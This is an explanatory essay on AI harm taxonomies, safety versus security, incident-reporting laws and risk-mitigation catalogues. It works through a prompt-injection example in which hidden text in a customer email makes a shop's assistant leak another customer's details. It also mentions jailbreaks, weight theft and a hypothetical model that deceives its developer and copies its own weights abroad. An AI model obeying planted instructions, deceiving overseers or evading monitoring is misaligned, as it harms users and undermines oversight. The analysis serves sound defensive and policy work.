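For the two hospital patients, the premise of equal loss is mostly true. It is also practical, because the person recording the harm doesn't have to know why it happened. Qi and colleagues note that the line between ordinary users and adversaries can be unclear. Some people provoke chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. An analyst can record who was hurt by a chatbot's abusive messages without deciding whether the people who provoked it were attackers.

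But the cause often affects what happens next. The neighbour who saw a diagnosis by accident may feel embarrassed and say nothing. The thief went looking for it and may try to blackmail the patient or sell the information. On the day of the leak, the two patients have lost the same amount of privacy, but the June patient is in more danger. A hospital would be wrong to give both cases the same priority because they share a label.

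The cause of a harm can also affect whether the victim gets compensation. According to Qi and colleagues, a US company that released a model without any safeguards could be liable if the model's failure hurt someone. If the company had followed good practice and users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might decide that the company did not cause the harm. Two people with the same injury could then have very different chances in court, so a lawyer would need to know about the attack as well as the injury. Liability for AI is unsettled in the United States, and courts may not rule this way.

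### Comparing losses on one scale

The hospital has to compare accidents with attacks because the same budget pays for preventing both. It therefore needs to know how severe and how likely each harm is. Harm categories help with severity, because a leaked diagnosis is about equally bad whether an accident or an attack caused it. Likelihood is harder to put on a common scale.

Past accidents are a fairly good guide to future ones, but past attacks are a worse guide because attackers change their methods. Rare accidents can still surprise people, but Qi and colleagues consider accidental risks relatively stable once identified. They add that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times might work every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. At that rate, if the hospital's chatbot has a million conversations a year, its records will show about one accidental leak a year.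 Nobody could predict from those records that a thief who discovered the right wording could collect a thousand diagnoses in an afternoon.

Safety and security engineers therefore often try to minimise different things:

- **Safety:** the average loss over the situations a system will probably meet.
- **Security:** the largest loss that an attacker could cause.

Safety and security goals can conflict. In adversarial training, developers train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Qi and colleagues report that this can make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital, for instance, might have to choose between two versions of a model that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, only one of which has had adversarial training.

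| Version | Errors on ordinary prescriptions | Errors on prescriptions that an attacker has altered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 90% |
| Adversarially trained | 6% | 30% |

If attackers alter a share *p* of all prescriptions, the overall error rates are:

standard version = 2% × (1 − *p*) + 90% × *p*

adversarially trained version = 6% × (1 − *p*) + 30% × *p*

The two rates are equal when *p* is 6.25%. If attackers alter only 1% of prescriptions, the standard version makes errors on about 2.9% of all prescriptions and the adversarially trained version on about 6.2%. A safety engineer would probably choose the standard version. A security engineer might choose the adversarially trained version because its worst-case error rate is much lower.

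A common unit is useful here because both engineers can count wrongly checked prescriptions, and the calculation shows exactly what they disagree about. But the unit doesn't give them the value of *p*, which may change after they choose. If they pick the standard version because attacks are rare, attacks may become more common once attackers find out that nine in ten succeed.

Counting harm also shows the value of defences that fail against a determined attacker, since they may still prevent a lot of harm. Security researchers often dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it, because a determined attacker would use that attack. A watermark, for example, is a hidden signal that developers can put into AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise them later. Qi and colleagues expect that capable attackers can often remove it, but it still helps when nobody tries, and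 a measure of harm prevented includes those cases.

### Security failures that have not hurt anyone

Security teams also protect things whose loss may not have hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues describe a debate about jailbreaking, where a common example is a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a bomb. Critics say the instructions are too crude to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that a safeguard has still failed, and that the same failure will matter more as models become more capable. An analyst who records only harm would not record the failed safeguard until someone built the bomb.

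The theft of a model's weights (its parameters) is a harder case because so much is at stake. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model where the developer can't monitor it or cut off access. Suppose an intruder copies a leading model's weights in March and the developer discovers the theft in April, with no sign that anyone has used the copy.

A security team would record the theft at once, even if nobody had been hurt. Lin and colleagues describe security in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and this case has all three.

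Whether a harm-based record includes the theft of model weights depends on who counts as a victim. The public is no worse off yet, so for them the copied weights are a risk source. The developer has lost exclusive control of a valuable secret, which many people would call a harm. But it still has its own copy and can sell the same service, so it may not lose any money until a competitor uses the stolen copy. Recording the theft as a commercial loss would also miss the main concern, which is what someone might do with the model.

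### Stolen weights under current incident definitions

Officials have had to decide which events count as AI incidents, and their definitions treat the theft differently.

#### The OECD

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. It also includes violations of industrial property rights, so the developer's loss might qualify.

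The theft fits the rest of the definition less well, because an intruder who copies a file is not developing or using an AI system, and nothing has malfunctioned. It is easier to call the theft an AI hazard, since it could plausibly lead to an incident. Even this is a slightly generous reading, because the harm would come from someone's later use of the model, not from the copying.

These definitions do not by themselves oblige a company to report anything. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) offers countries 29 shared reporting criteria that cover both incidents and hazards. Governments can use them for voluntary or compulsory reporting, alongside their own laws.

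#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, an incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads to one of these outcomes, and the deadline for reporting it depends on which:

| Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
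| A breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Near misses are not included. The outcome involving fundamental rights is not strictly a harm, since a company can breach a legal duty without leaving anyone worse off. That outcome could therefore cover some security events, such as the theft of job applicants' personal data from a hiring system, even before anyone misuses the data.

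Model weights are not personal data, so the theft of weights that were never used would probably have to count as serious harm to property. The developer would have to accept both that it had suffered this harm while still holding its own copy and that the theft was an incident "of an AI system", which seems doubtful.

Article 73 of the Act sets these deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes one aim of the article as detecting risks early. For most of the outcomes, "early" has to mean before the harm happens again, because someone must already have suffered it.

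The Commission's page gives August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed the EU's timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in the uses the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for those under existing product laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, so the delay does not directly change its date. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply.

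Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have other duties. Foo (2025), in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, reports that they must protect these models against theft and misuse and report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate template for reporting incidents with these models. The rules for high-risk systems therefore don't settle whether the developer in this case would have to report the theft in the EU.

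#### California and New York

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
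- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Theft of model weights that are never used is not on this list. California's lawmakers mentioned weight theft by name, but included it only if it results in death or bodily injury.

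New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of event. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a catastrophic risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage to property. The law counts intangible property, and a leading model's weights might be worth that much, but a fall in the developer's share price does not count as damage. The model itself must also do something, such as help to make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Even a very expensive theft would therefore not ordinarily qualify, because the model does nothing in an ordinary theft.

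Suppose a model deceives its developer and copies its own weights to a server abroad, in a way that shows a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The developer would have to report the deception even if nobody was hurt. Oddly, if a human intruder put the same weights on the same server, the developer would have to report it only if someone died or was injured.

Developers in California generally have 15 days to report an incident. In New York they have 72 hours from when they conclude, or have good reason to believe, that one has happened. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to the unused theft, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier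 AI Models*.

An earlier version of New York's law might have covered the theft. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a definition that included any event, such as the compromise or release of weights, that gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The law firm Alston & Bird also says that version included unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights. New York replaced this definition with California's in 2026.

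#### Six security events compared

This table applies the definitions to hypothetical cases. The EU column covers only the rules for high-risk systems.

| Event | OECD | EU "serious incident" | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters a hospital's diagnostic model, and a patient dies | Incident | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Only if the intruder gained access to the weights of a frontier model |
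| An attacker misleads an AI system that controls a power grid, causing a one-hour blackout that hurts nobody | Incident | Probably not, because the disruption is reversible | No |
| A thief uses a frontier model's stolen weights in an attack that kills someone | Incident | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Yes |
| A thief steals a frontier model's weights and does not use them | Probably a hazard | Doubtful | No |
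| A frontier model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Hazard | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Someone poisons a model's training data, but the developer notices before release | Hazard | No | No |

Other provisions in these laws address the thefts that their incident definitions leave out. New York requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The EU's requirement that providers protect powerful models against theft has a similar purpose. These rules apply before anything goes wrong, so they don't depend on a category of harm.

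### Including near misses and potential harm

A supporter of harm categories can answer that a record may also include potential harm. The AIID accepts near harm, the OECD has a category for hazards, and California and New York include deception that has hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk fields include near misses in their systems for detecting problems, while AI has no widely used equivalent. An analyst could file the stolen weights under loss of life, mark the harm as potential, and use the same categories for accidents and attacks.

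This solves the problem of the missing entry, but one drawback is that "could plausibly lead to harm" has no obvious limit. A theft of weights qualifies, and so might a failed attempt, a server with a weak password, or an outdated program. A company that recorded all of these would have a list of vulnerabilities, which its security team probably already keeps.

A broad definition also takes a lot of staff time. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring can produce large numbers of alerts, which people then have to check. If a company's monitors raise 2,000 alerts a week and each takes five minutes to check, the checking takes about 167 hours a week, roughly the work of four full-time employees. More monitoring wouldn't catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

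The severity of a potential harm is a forecast. An analyst can count the patients a faulty model injured, but the stolen weights might lead to nothing or to thousands of deaths. Perset and colleagues considered the severity, type and impact of the harm among the criteria for their reporting framework. Someone reporting the theft could only guess at these, and the guess would depend on who the thief was and what the model could do. Mixing such guesses with observed injuries would make totals on the common scale hard to interpret.

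Reports of security failures can also help attackers. Qi and colleagues describe a similar problem with nuclear technology, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. New York's law exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires the state to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2028. This protects developers, but outside researchers will learn less about attacks than they would from a full public record.

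Without compulsory reporting, many thefts may never appear in incident data. The OECD's monitor includes hazards, but *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) analyzes events that journalists covered, and a developer that discovers a theft has little reason to tell the press.

Governments can reduce this burden by setting different reporting rules for different events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and considers near misses, thresholds for mandatory reports and voluntary channels. A government could require developers to report every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and leave less serious near misses to voluntary reporting. Such thefts should be rare enough that checking the reports would take little time, and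 officials would have a chance to act before anyone used the stolen model. But the rule would apply to a security event, so developers would not need a harm category to know when to report.

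## The case that a harm category does not select a countermeasure

An engineer who has to stop a leak of personal data needs to know how it happened. The category "loss of privacy" describes what the victim suffered, whether the cause was a thief, a badly configured folder or a model that had memorised too much. The argument against choosing technical countermeasures by harm category has three steps:

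1. A technical control acts on a mechanism, at some point between the source and the harm.
2. One harm can come about through many mechanisms, and one mechanism can lead to many harms.
3. A harm category on its own therefore leaves open which control to use.

A harm category would be enough to choose a control only if the same control worked against every mechanism that leads to the harm. The argument is therefore strongest when the mechanisms have nothing in common until someone gets hurt, and weaker when they all share a step where a person or a program can recognise the harm and stop it.

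Choosing a control for a harm normally means first identifying the mechanism that causes the harm, then selecting a control for that mechanism. The first step is the weaker one because a harm category gives little help in identifying the mechanism.

### Three causes of the same leak

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI assistant, based on a language model, to answer customers' emails. Ben asks about a delivery, and the reply includes the home address and phone number of another customer, Ana. This leak would fall under loss of privacy in MIT's Domain Taxonomy. It could have at least three causes.

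One is an instruction hidden in Ben's email. The shop lets the assistant search every order because staff also use it to answer questions about any customer. In white text on a white background at the bottom of the email, Ben has told the assistant to include Ana's details, and it does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, defines it as the use of malicious prompts to make a language model act in unintended ways. MITRE's *Indirect* covers cases where the model picks up the malicious text from another source, such as a website or, here, an incoming email.

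The software company Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* traces prompt injection to the fact that a language model receives everything as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably tell the instructions of the company using it from an outsider's. A shop that uses an assistant to read customers' emails has to stop text in those emails from working as a command, or limit what the assistant can do while it handles them.

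Another possible cause is a wrong access permission. Ben's email contains no planted instruction, but an administrator has accidentally given his account access to a folder that contains Ana's order. The assistant finds the order there and copies it into its reply. The shop should correct the permission and make its database check who owns each record before releasing it. Even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have sent the same reply.

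The third possibility is memorised training data. The shop's supplier trained the model on old customer emails, including several from Ana. Ben's question resembles one of hers, and the model reproduces her address without looking anything up. Changing the database permissions would not help, because the model's parameters already hold the address. The supplier has to retrain the model, either without personal data or with a method that limits how much the model can learn from any one record.

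Memorised data can leak by accident or because someone extracts it. Hoffmann describes an attack that could make ChatGPT output parts of its training data, including phone numbers and addresses.

| Cause of the leak | Fix | A measure that would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Stop text in customers' emails from working as a command | Removing personal data from the training set |
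| Wrong permission | Correct the permission and check who owns each record | Training the model to ignore planted instructions |
| Memorised training data | Remove personal data and train the model again | Changing the database permissions |

The fixes overlap a little. Limiting the assistant to the sender's own orders would reduce what an attacker could steal with a planted instruction. But it would not stop the assistant from revealing the memorised address, so an engineer who knew only that someone's privacy had been breached could choose the wrong fix.

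### One technique with several harms

The same planted instruction could have made the assistant approve a refund, insult a customer or cancel an order. Each outcome belongs in a different harm category, although all three result from the same weakness.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has collected scenarios of this kind, and myctrl.tools reproduces several of them. In one, an attacker plants prompts in an email assistant to read sensitive information and change the content of emails. In another, a job applicant splits an instruction across a CV, and the model evaluating it recommends the applicant regardless of what the CV shows. In a third, hidden text on a web page makes a model leak the user's private conversation. The victims include people whose data leaked and better-qualified applicants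 who missed out on the job.

Sorting risks by harm can make a shared weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose planted instructions cost a shop £20,000 a year in privacy claims, £20,000 in false refunds and £20,000 in lost orders. A fix costing £40,000 a year would prevent all three. If a separate team handles each kind of harm, no team can justify the fix from its own losses, even though the fix would save the shop £20,000 a year overall.

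### How well a harm category predicts the cause

MIT's Causal Taxonomy would separate the three causes of the shop's leak. The planted instruction is a deliberate human act, the wrong permission is a human mistake, and the memorised address is an unintended result of the AI system's behaviour. If nearly all privacy risks had the same kind of cause, an engineer could make a good guess from the harm category alone.

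The 2026 version of the repository shows how varied the causes are. In a supplementary table, Slattery and colleagues break down the risks in each subdomain by entity and intent, which gives nine possible combinations:

| Entity and intent | Loss of privacy | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 12% | 69% |
| Human, unintentional | 9% | 5% |
| Human, other | 5% | 4% |
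| AI, intentional | 1% | 0% |
| AI, unintentional | 42% | 5% |
| AI, other | 17% | 0% |
| Other, intentional | 0% | 5% |
| Other, unintentional | 4% | 4% |
| Other, other | 10% | 7% |

More than two-thirds of security entries share one combination, while the most common combination for privacy covers 42%. The security column adds up to 99% because of rounding.

#### Calculating the entropy

Entropy puts a number on this spread. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the combination after learning only the subdomain. The formula is:

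entropy = the sum, over all combinations, of share × log₂(1 ÷ share)

Entropy is measured in bits. If all the entries had the same combination, entropy would be 0, because there would be nothing to guess. Two equally common combinations give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Nine equally common ones give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, which is the maximum here.

In the privacy column, the 42% share contributes 0.42 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.42), or about 0.53 bits. All nine combinations add up to 2.44 bits for privacy, and the same calculation gives 1.66 bits for security. Guessing the combination is therefore about as hard as choosing among 5.4 equally likely options (2 to the power of 2.44) for a privacy risk, and 3.2 for a security risk. The 2025 preprint gives similar results, at about 2.6 bits for privacy and 1.7 for security.

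Some of this spread comes from vague descriptions. More than a third of the privacy entries have "other" for entity, intent or both, which often means the cause was unspecified in the document. Without such entries, the table has four combinations and a maximum entropy of 2 bits. Privacy then has 1.34 bits and security 0.67, so the difference between them does not depend on the vague entries.

#### What the numbers mean

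Like the repository's other figures, these shares count descriptions in documents, not how often each cause leads to a real leak. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a wide spread may mean a risk is complex or that authors disagree about it. Privacy has only about 80 entries, so its 1% share is probably a single entry.

Security has a lower entropy partly because of how MIT defines it. The subdomain's name includes attacks, which are deliberate, so most of its entries unsurprisingly describe deliberate acts by people. Loss of privacy is mainly a harm, and its name does not include a cause.

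The same calculation for some other subdomains gives these results:

| Subdomain | Most common combination | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Other, other (35%) | 2.74 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Human, unintentional (38%) | 2.66 |
| Loss of privacy | AI, unintentional (42%) | 2.44 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI, unintentional (64%) | 1.78 |
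| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, intentional (69%) | 1.66 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Human, intentional (77%) | 1.27 |

Fraud has the lowest entropy, so its entity and intent are the easiest to predict, but this is little help in choosing a control. The subdomain includes cloned voices, fake websites, student plagiarism and sexual deepfakes, and learning to recognise cloned voices does not protect a bank against fake websites. Low entropy only means that the causal labels are similar, and those labels are very broad.

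### Attacks with the same causal labels

Adding timing to entity and intent still does not select a countermeasure. The repository's most common full label, "human, intentional, post-deployment", mostly covers misuse of AI, but it also fits very different attacks on AI systems.

The attacks in this table come from the descriptions by Slattery and colleagues. The defences are common ones, and none is complete.

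| Attack on a model in use | What the attacker does | A typical defence |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Writes prompts that get around the model's restrictions | Train the model to refuse, and screen prompts and answers |
| Adversarial input | Makes small changes to an image or other input so that the model misreads it | Train on altered inputs, or check the result against a second sensor |
| Model extraction | Uses many questions and answers to learn how the model works or to copy it | Limit the number of questions and look for unusual patterns |
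| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data | Limit how much the model can learn from one record |

Limiting queries makes a model harder to copy, but it does not prevent a crash caused by a single misread road sign. Training on altered images does not protect the privacy of a patient whose record was in a hospital's training set. All four attacks would still be classified under the same entity, intent and timing.

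They also affect different parts of a system, which different people may look after. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks, of which 53.6% targeted weaknesses in the model, 35.2% in the data and 11.2% in how an organisation had deployed the system.

Even the name of an attack may be too broad to determine a countermeasure. Hoffmann warns that a defence against one attack on an AI system often fails against similar attacks of the same class. For example, a filter that recognises one jailbreaking prompt may miss the same request in another language. Conventional software is often easier to repair, because a developer can find the faulty code and replace it. A trained model may have no effective patch, or the patch may make it perform worse or create another weakness.

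### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann tried to connect harms to mitigations by deriving six mechanisms from the incidents CSET had labelled, then testing them on 200 randomly sampled incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that create sexual images of people without their consent | Ban the use, or set strict rules where society accepts it, as in defence |
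| AI misuse | A user turns a system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing | Restrict access and control outputs |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards | Assume that parts of the system will fail, and build in backups |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | A faulty formula that cut disabled people's home care in Arkansas | Test the system, set standards and let people challenge decisions |
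| Failure of human oversight | The person supervising the system misses or accepts its mistake | Test reviewers who relied on faulty voice recognition | Design the system around people's attention and reaction times |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad side effects where an organisation uses it | Starbucks software that gave staff unpredictable shifts | Assess the effects with the people concerned before adopting it |

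Road accidents can cause the same injuries but need different countermeasures. Researchers have found flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance system that an attacker could use to steer a car into oncoming traffic. The software can also make mistakes that an inattentive driver fails to correct. US safety investigators found many crashes in which the software had returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. Better protection against attackers would not give those drivers more time to react.

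In the random sample, AI failure played a part in 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had designed the system to do harm or a user had misused it. That distinction determines whether mitigation calls for action against the developer or the user.

Hoffmann's list improves on a harm category because it helps identify who has to act and roughly what they should do. But each of its six "mechanisms" covers many specific sequences of events. For example, all four attacks in the earlier table would count as attacks on an AI system.

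The furniture shop's leak is also hard to fit into the list. The planted instruction is an attack, and the memorised address is probably an AI failure. The wrong permission could be a failure too, but the model did nothing wrong. It could instead be an integration harm, because a working model had bad effects in the shop's system. But an assessment of the assistant's effects on customers might have missed one mistaken folder setting. An incident can also involve several mechanisms, as when an attack on a chatbot lets someone misuse it.

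Sometimes engineers know the mechanism behind a harm and still lack a reliable control. In the voice recognition case, a testing company used software to look for people who had taken English tests for others. Over three years, the software marked 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and reviewers then classified more than half of those tests as invalid. The UK government cancelled thousands of visas based on the results. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much. Making the software explain its results or teaching reviewers more about AI may not solve this, because explanations have sometimes made such biases worse, and people who know more about AI can distrust good recommendations and make less accurate decisions.

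### Catalogues that start from attacks

Security catalogues start with what an attacker does, so their users don't have to infer the mechanism from the harm. MITRE's ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at that stage, such as gathering information about a target. Each tactic contains techniques, which can have several subtechniques.

Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051 in MITRE ATLAS. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, attackers can enter a malicious prompt directly, plant it in material the model will read, or have a user's action or a system event trigger it. ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a machine-readable copy of those records, labels each link "mitigates", so a program can trace an attack to possible defences.

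Two of the mitigations for prompt injection show how much choice remains:

- **AI telemetry logging** means recording what goes into and comes out of a model. It could help the shop notice the leak and find Ben's hidden instruction, but it would not stop the email.
- **Generative AI guidelines** are standing instructions to the model about what it should and should not do. They could stop the email, but only if the model follows the shop's instructions instead of Ben's.

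In *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, Wilson (2025) proposes testing such guidelines automatically during development. Tests are necessary because the link in ATLAS identifies a mitigation that may help, but does not show whether that mitigation works for the shop's model, instructions and emails.

Some links between attacks and defences are also missing. Another MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, connects the two through the files, accounts and other digital objects that both affect. Its page for indirect prompt injection lists no such objects yet, so an engineer can't use it to find a defence against the shop's planted instruction.

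OWASP and NIST also organise security advice mainly around attacks, though some of their headings are closer to harms. Krawczyk and colleagues describe an OWASP guide that recommends controls for common attacks, including data poisoning and "privacy leakage". Data poisoning is an attack, but a privacy leak is a result that can have many causes, as the furniture shop example shows. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2024) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, such as obtaining private data. A goal is an intended outcome, so it doesn't identify the cause either. The rest of the classification narrows the choice of control, for example by specifying whether the attacker can change the training data or only send questions to the finished model.

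Attack catalogues have a more basic gap, because they cover only deliberate attacks. ATLAS would help the shop with the planted instruction but not with the administrator's mistake, and it would help with memorised data mainly if someone had extracted it deliberately. If the shop replaced its list of harms with a list of attacks, it could overlook two of the three causes of the leak.

Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS better suited to day-to-day security work and CSET's harm taxonomy useful for ranking threats by impact. On that view, the shop would use harms to decide how urgent the leak is and the mechanism to decide what to repair.

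### Content classifiers built on harm categories

Content classifiers are a good counterexample to the argument. These programs check text or images for prohibited material, and developers often build them directly from a list of harm categories. Llama Guard, an early example that Meta released in 2023, is a language model that checks prompts and answers for categories such as violence and hate, sexual content, and suicide and self-harm. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, similarly tests chatbots' answers in 12 categories of hazard.

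For these systems, the category does select the control. If a developer adds self-harm to the list, the classifier starts blocking encouragement to self-harm. It can do so whether the cause is a deceptive prompt, bad training examples or a misinterpreted question, because the chatbot's output must pass through the classifier before anyone reads it.

MIT's data fit this explanation. In the toxic content subdomain, the most common combination is an AI system with "other" intent, at 57%. Slattery and colleagues gave the same causal labels (AI, "other" intent and post-deployment) to every risk they coded from the AILuminate document. These descriptions mostly leave out why a model produces harmful text, and a classifier can work without that information.

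This reply to the argument works when the harm is visible in the text itself, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous no matter who reads them. But the harm in sending Ana's address depends on the recipient, since an email that would be a normal delivery confirmation to Ana violates her privacy when it goes to Ben. If the shop correctly sends 2,000 addresses a day and one to the wrong person, a classifier that blocked every address would stop 2,000 useful emails to prevent one leak.

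The shop could instead compare each address in a reply with the recipient's own record. That check could catch a leak from any of the three causes, so the harm category does suggest a useful place for a control. But whoever designs the check has to know where the shop keeps addresses and who may see them, which "loss of privacy" does not specify. The check might also miss a description such as "the blue house opposite the station".

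Discrimination is even harder to detect. A letter refusing a loan may look ordinary, and the unfairness may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions, so a classifier that reads one letter at a time would not detect it.

Hoffmann points out that a model lacks the context to detect a malicious purpose, so a safeguard against writing phishing emails will probably block some honest emails. A stricter classifier prevents more misuse but makes the model less useful.

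Attackers also look for ways around classifiers. Hoffmann reports that hackers use dozens of prompting methods to obtain malware and scam websites from language models. Red Hat calls guardrails, the filters around a model, a safety net at best, because they detect attacks already known. *When DLP Falls Short*, an October 2026 paper from the security training organisation SANS, argues that effective protection against data theft combines defences that examine content with network controls that work regardless of the application sending the data. A harm category can help define what the content filter looks for, but the network controls depend on the route the data would take.

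### Recovery and redress

Harm categories are also useful after something has gone wrong. If Ana's phone number leaks, she may need a new one. If her card details leak, her bank has to replace the card, and if she loses money, someone has to refund it. Because these responses depend on what Ana lost, she needs the same help whether the cause was Ben's hidden instruction or an administrator's mistake.

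The Arkansas case that Hoffmann describes supports this point. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, it produced wrong results for more than 19% of people in the programme. Despite many complaints, neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI let people complain and have a human review the decision. A reviewer who can see that someone's needs have not changed can restore the lost hours before anyone finds the fault in the software.

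The reply therefore largely works for helping a known victim, but it works less well for finding the others, because who they are depends on the mechanism. If Ben planted an instruction, the shop should search its messages for similar ones and check which records the assistant sent in reply. If the permission was wrong, it should contact everyone whose order was in the folder. If the model memorised Ana's address, the people at risk include everyone whose personal details were in the training emails, and the supplier may have sold copies of the same model to other shops.

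## Catalogues that link risks to mitigations

Once the furniture shop knows that an instruction hidden in Ben's email caused the leak, it still has to find a control that would stop the next one. Attack catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS offer some suggestions, but they leave out accidents. Several groups have built broader catalogues of risks and mitigations, which connect the two in different ways:

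- **A list** puts risks and mitigations in the same place, and the reader works out which belong together.
- **A shared tag** gives a risk and a mitigation the same label, so a search for that label finds both.
- **A typed relation** records what the mitigation does to the risk, for example that it detects an attack or removes its source.

A tag can be misleading even when it is accurate. Encrypting stored orders would be correctly tagged "privacy", but it would not have stopped Ben's email, because the assistant has to be able to read the orders it searches.

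### MIT's mitigation taxonomy

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT AI Risk Repository team, takes 831 mitigations from 13 documents dated 2023 to 2025 and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Outside audits, releasing a model in stages |
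| Governance & oversight | 248 | 30% | Ethics boards, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency & accountability | 171 | 21% | Published safety test results, appeals for users |
| Technical & security | 101 | 12% | Filters on a model's inputs and outputs |
| Did not fit | 16 | 2% | "Avoiding hype" |

The technical and security category has four subcategories:

| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents | Examples |
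|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety engineering | 38 | 7 | Filters, training a model to withstand attacks |
| Model & infrastructure security | 32 | 11 | Multi-factor login, locks on server rooms |
| Content safety controls | 22 | 6 | Watermarks, detection of prohibited content |
| Model alignment | 9 | 5 | Training on people's ratings of a model's answers |

The figure of 101 is not a count of security controls. MIT's operational process category includes penetration testing (trying to break into a system), rules on who may use a model, and plans for responding to an attack. Model alignment, by contrast, is mostly about making a model do what people want, whether or not anyone is attacking it. A security engineer would therefore have to search at least two of the four categories.

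The 12% share also does not mean that technical measures are unimportant or rare, because Saeri and colleagues chose widely discussed documents without a systematic search, and two of them, from NIST and the UK government, supplied 45% of the entries. The counts also depend on how broadly a term is used. "Risk management" has 125 entries and appears in all 13 documents, but it covers very different activities. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier account of the project, gives the examples of assessing an AI developer's safety framework and updating the checks a company makes before it buys a generative AI system.

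#### Does each mitigation have a risk?

The team tried grouping mitigations by the risk they address, but found that more of them fitted a scheme based on the stage of an AI system's life and on whether the mitigation acts on technology or on people. The categories therefore describe actions, and a user has to look elsewhere for the risk each mitigation is meant to address.

Some of the 13 documents do make that connection. Adding up the team's figures for each document gives these totals:

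| How the document connects mitigations to risks | Documents | Mitigations from them |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 7 | 539 |
| Implicitly, by mentioning a risk in a description | 2 | 221 |
| Not at all | 4 | 71 |

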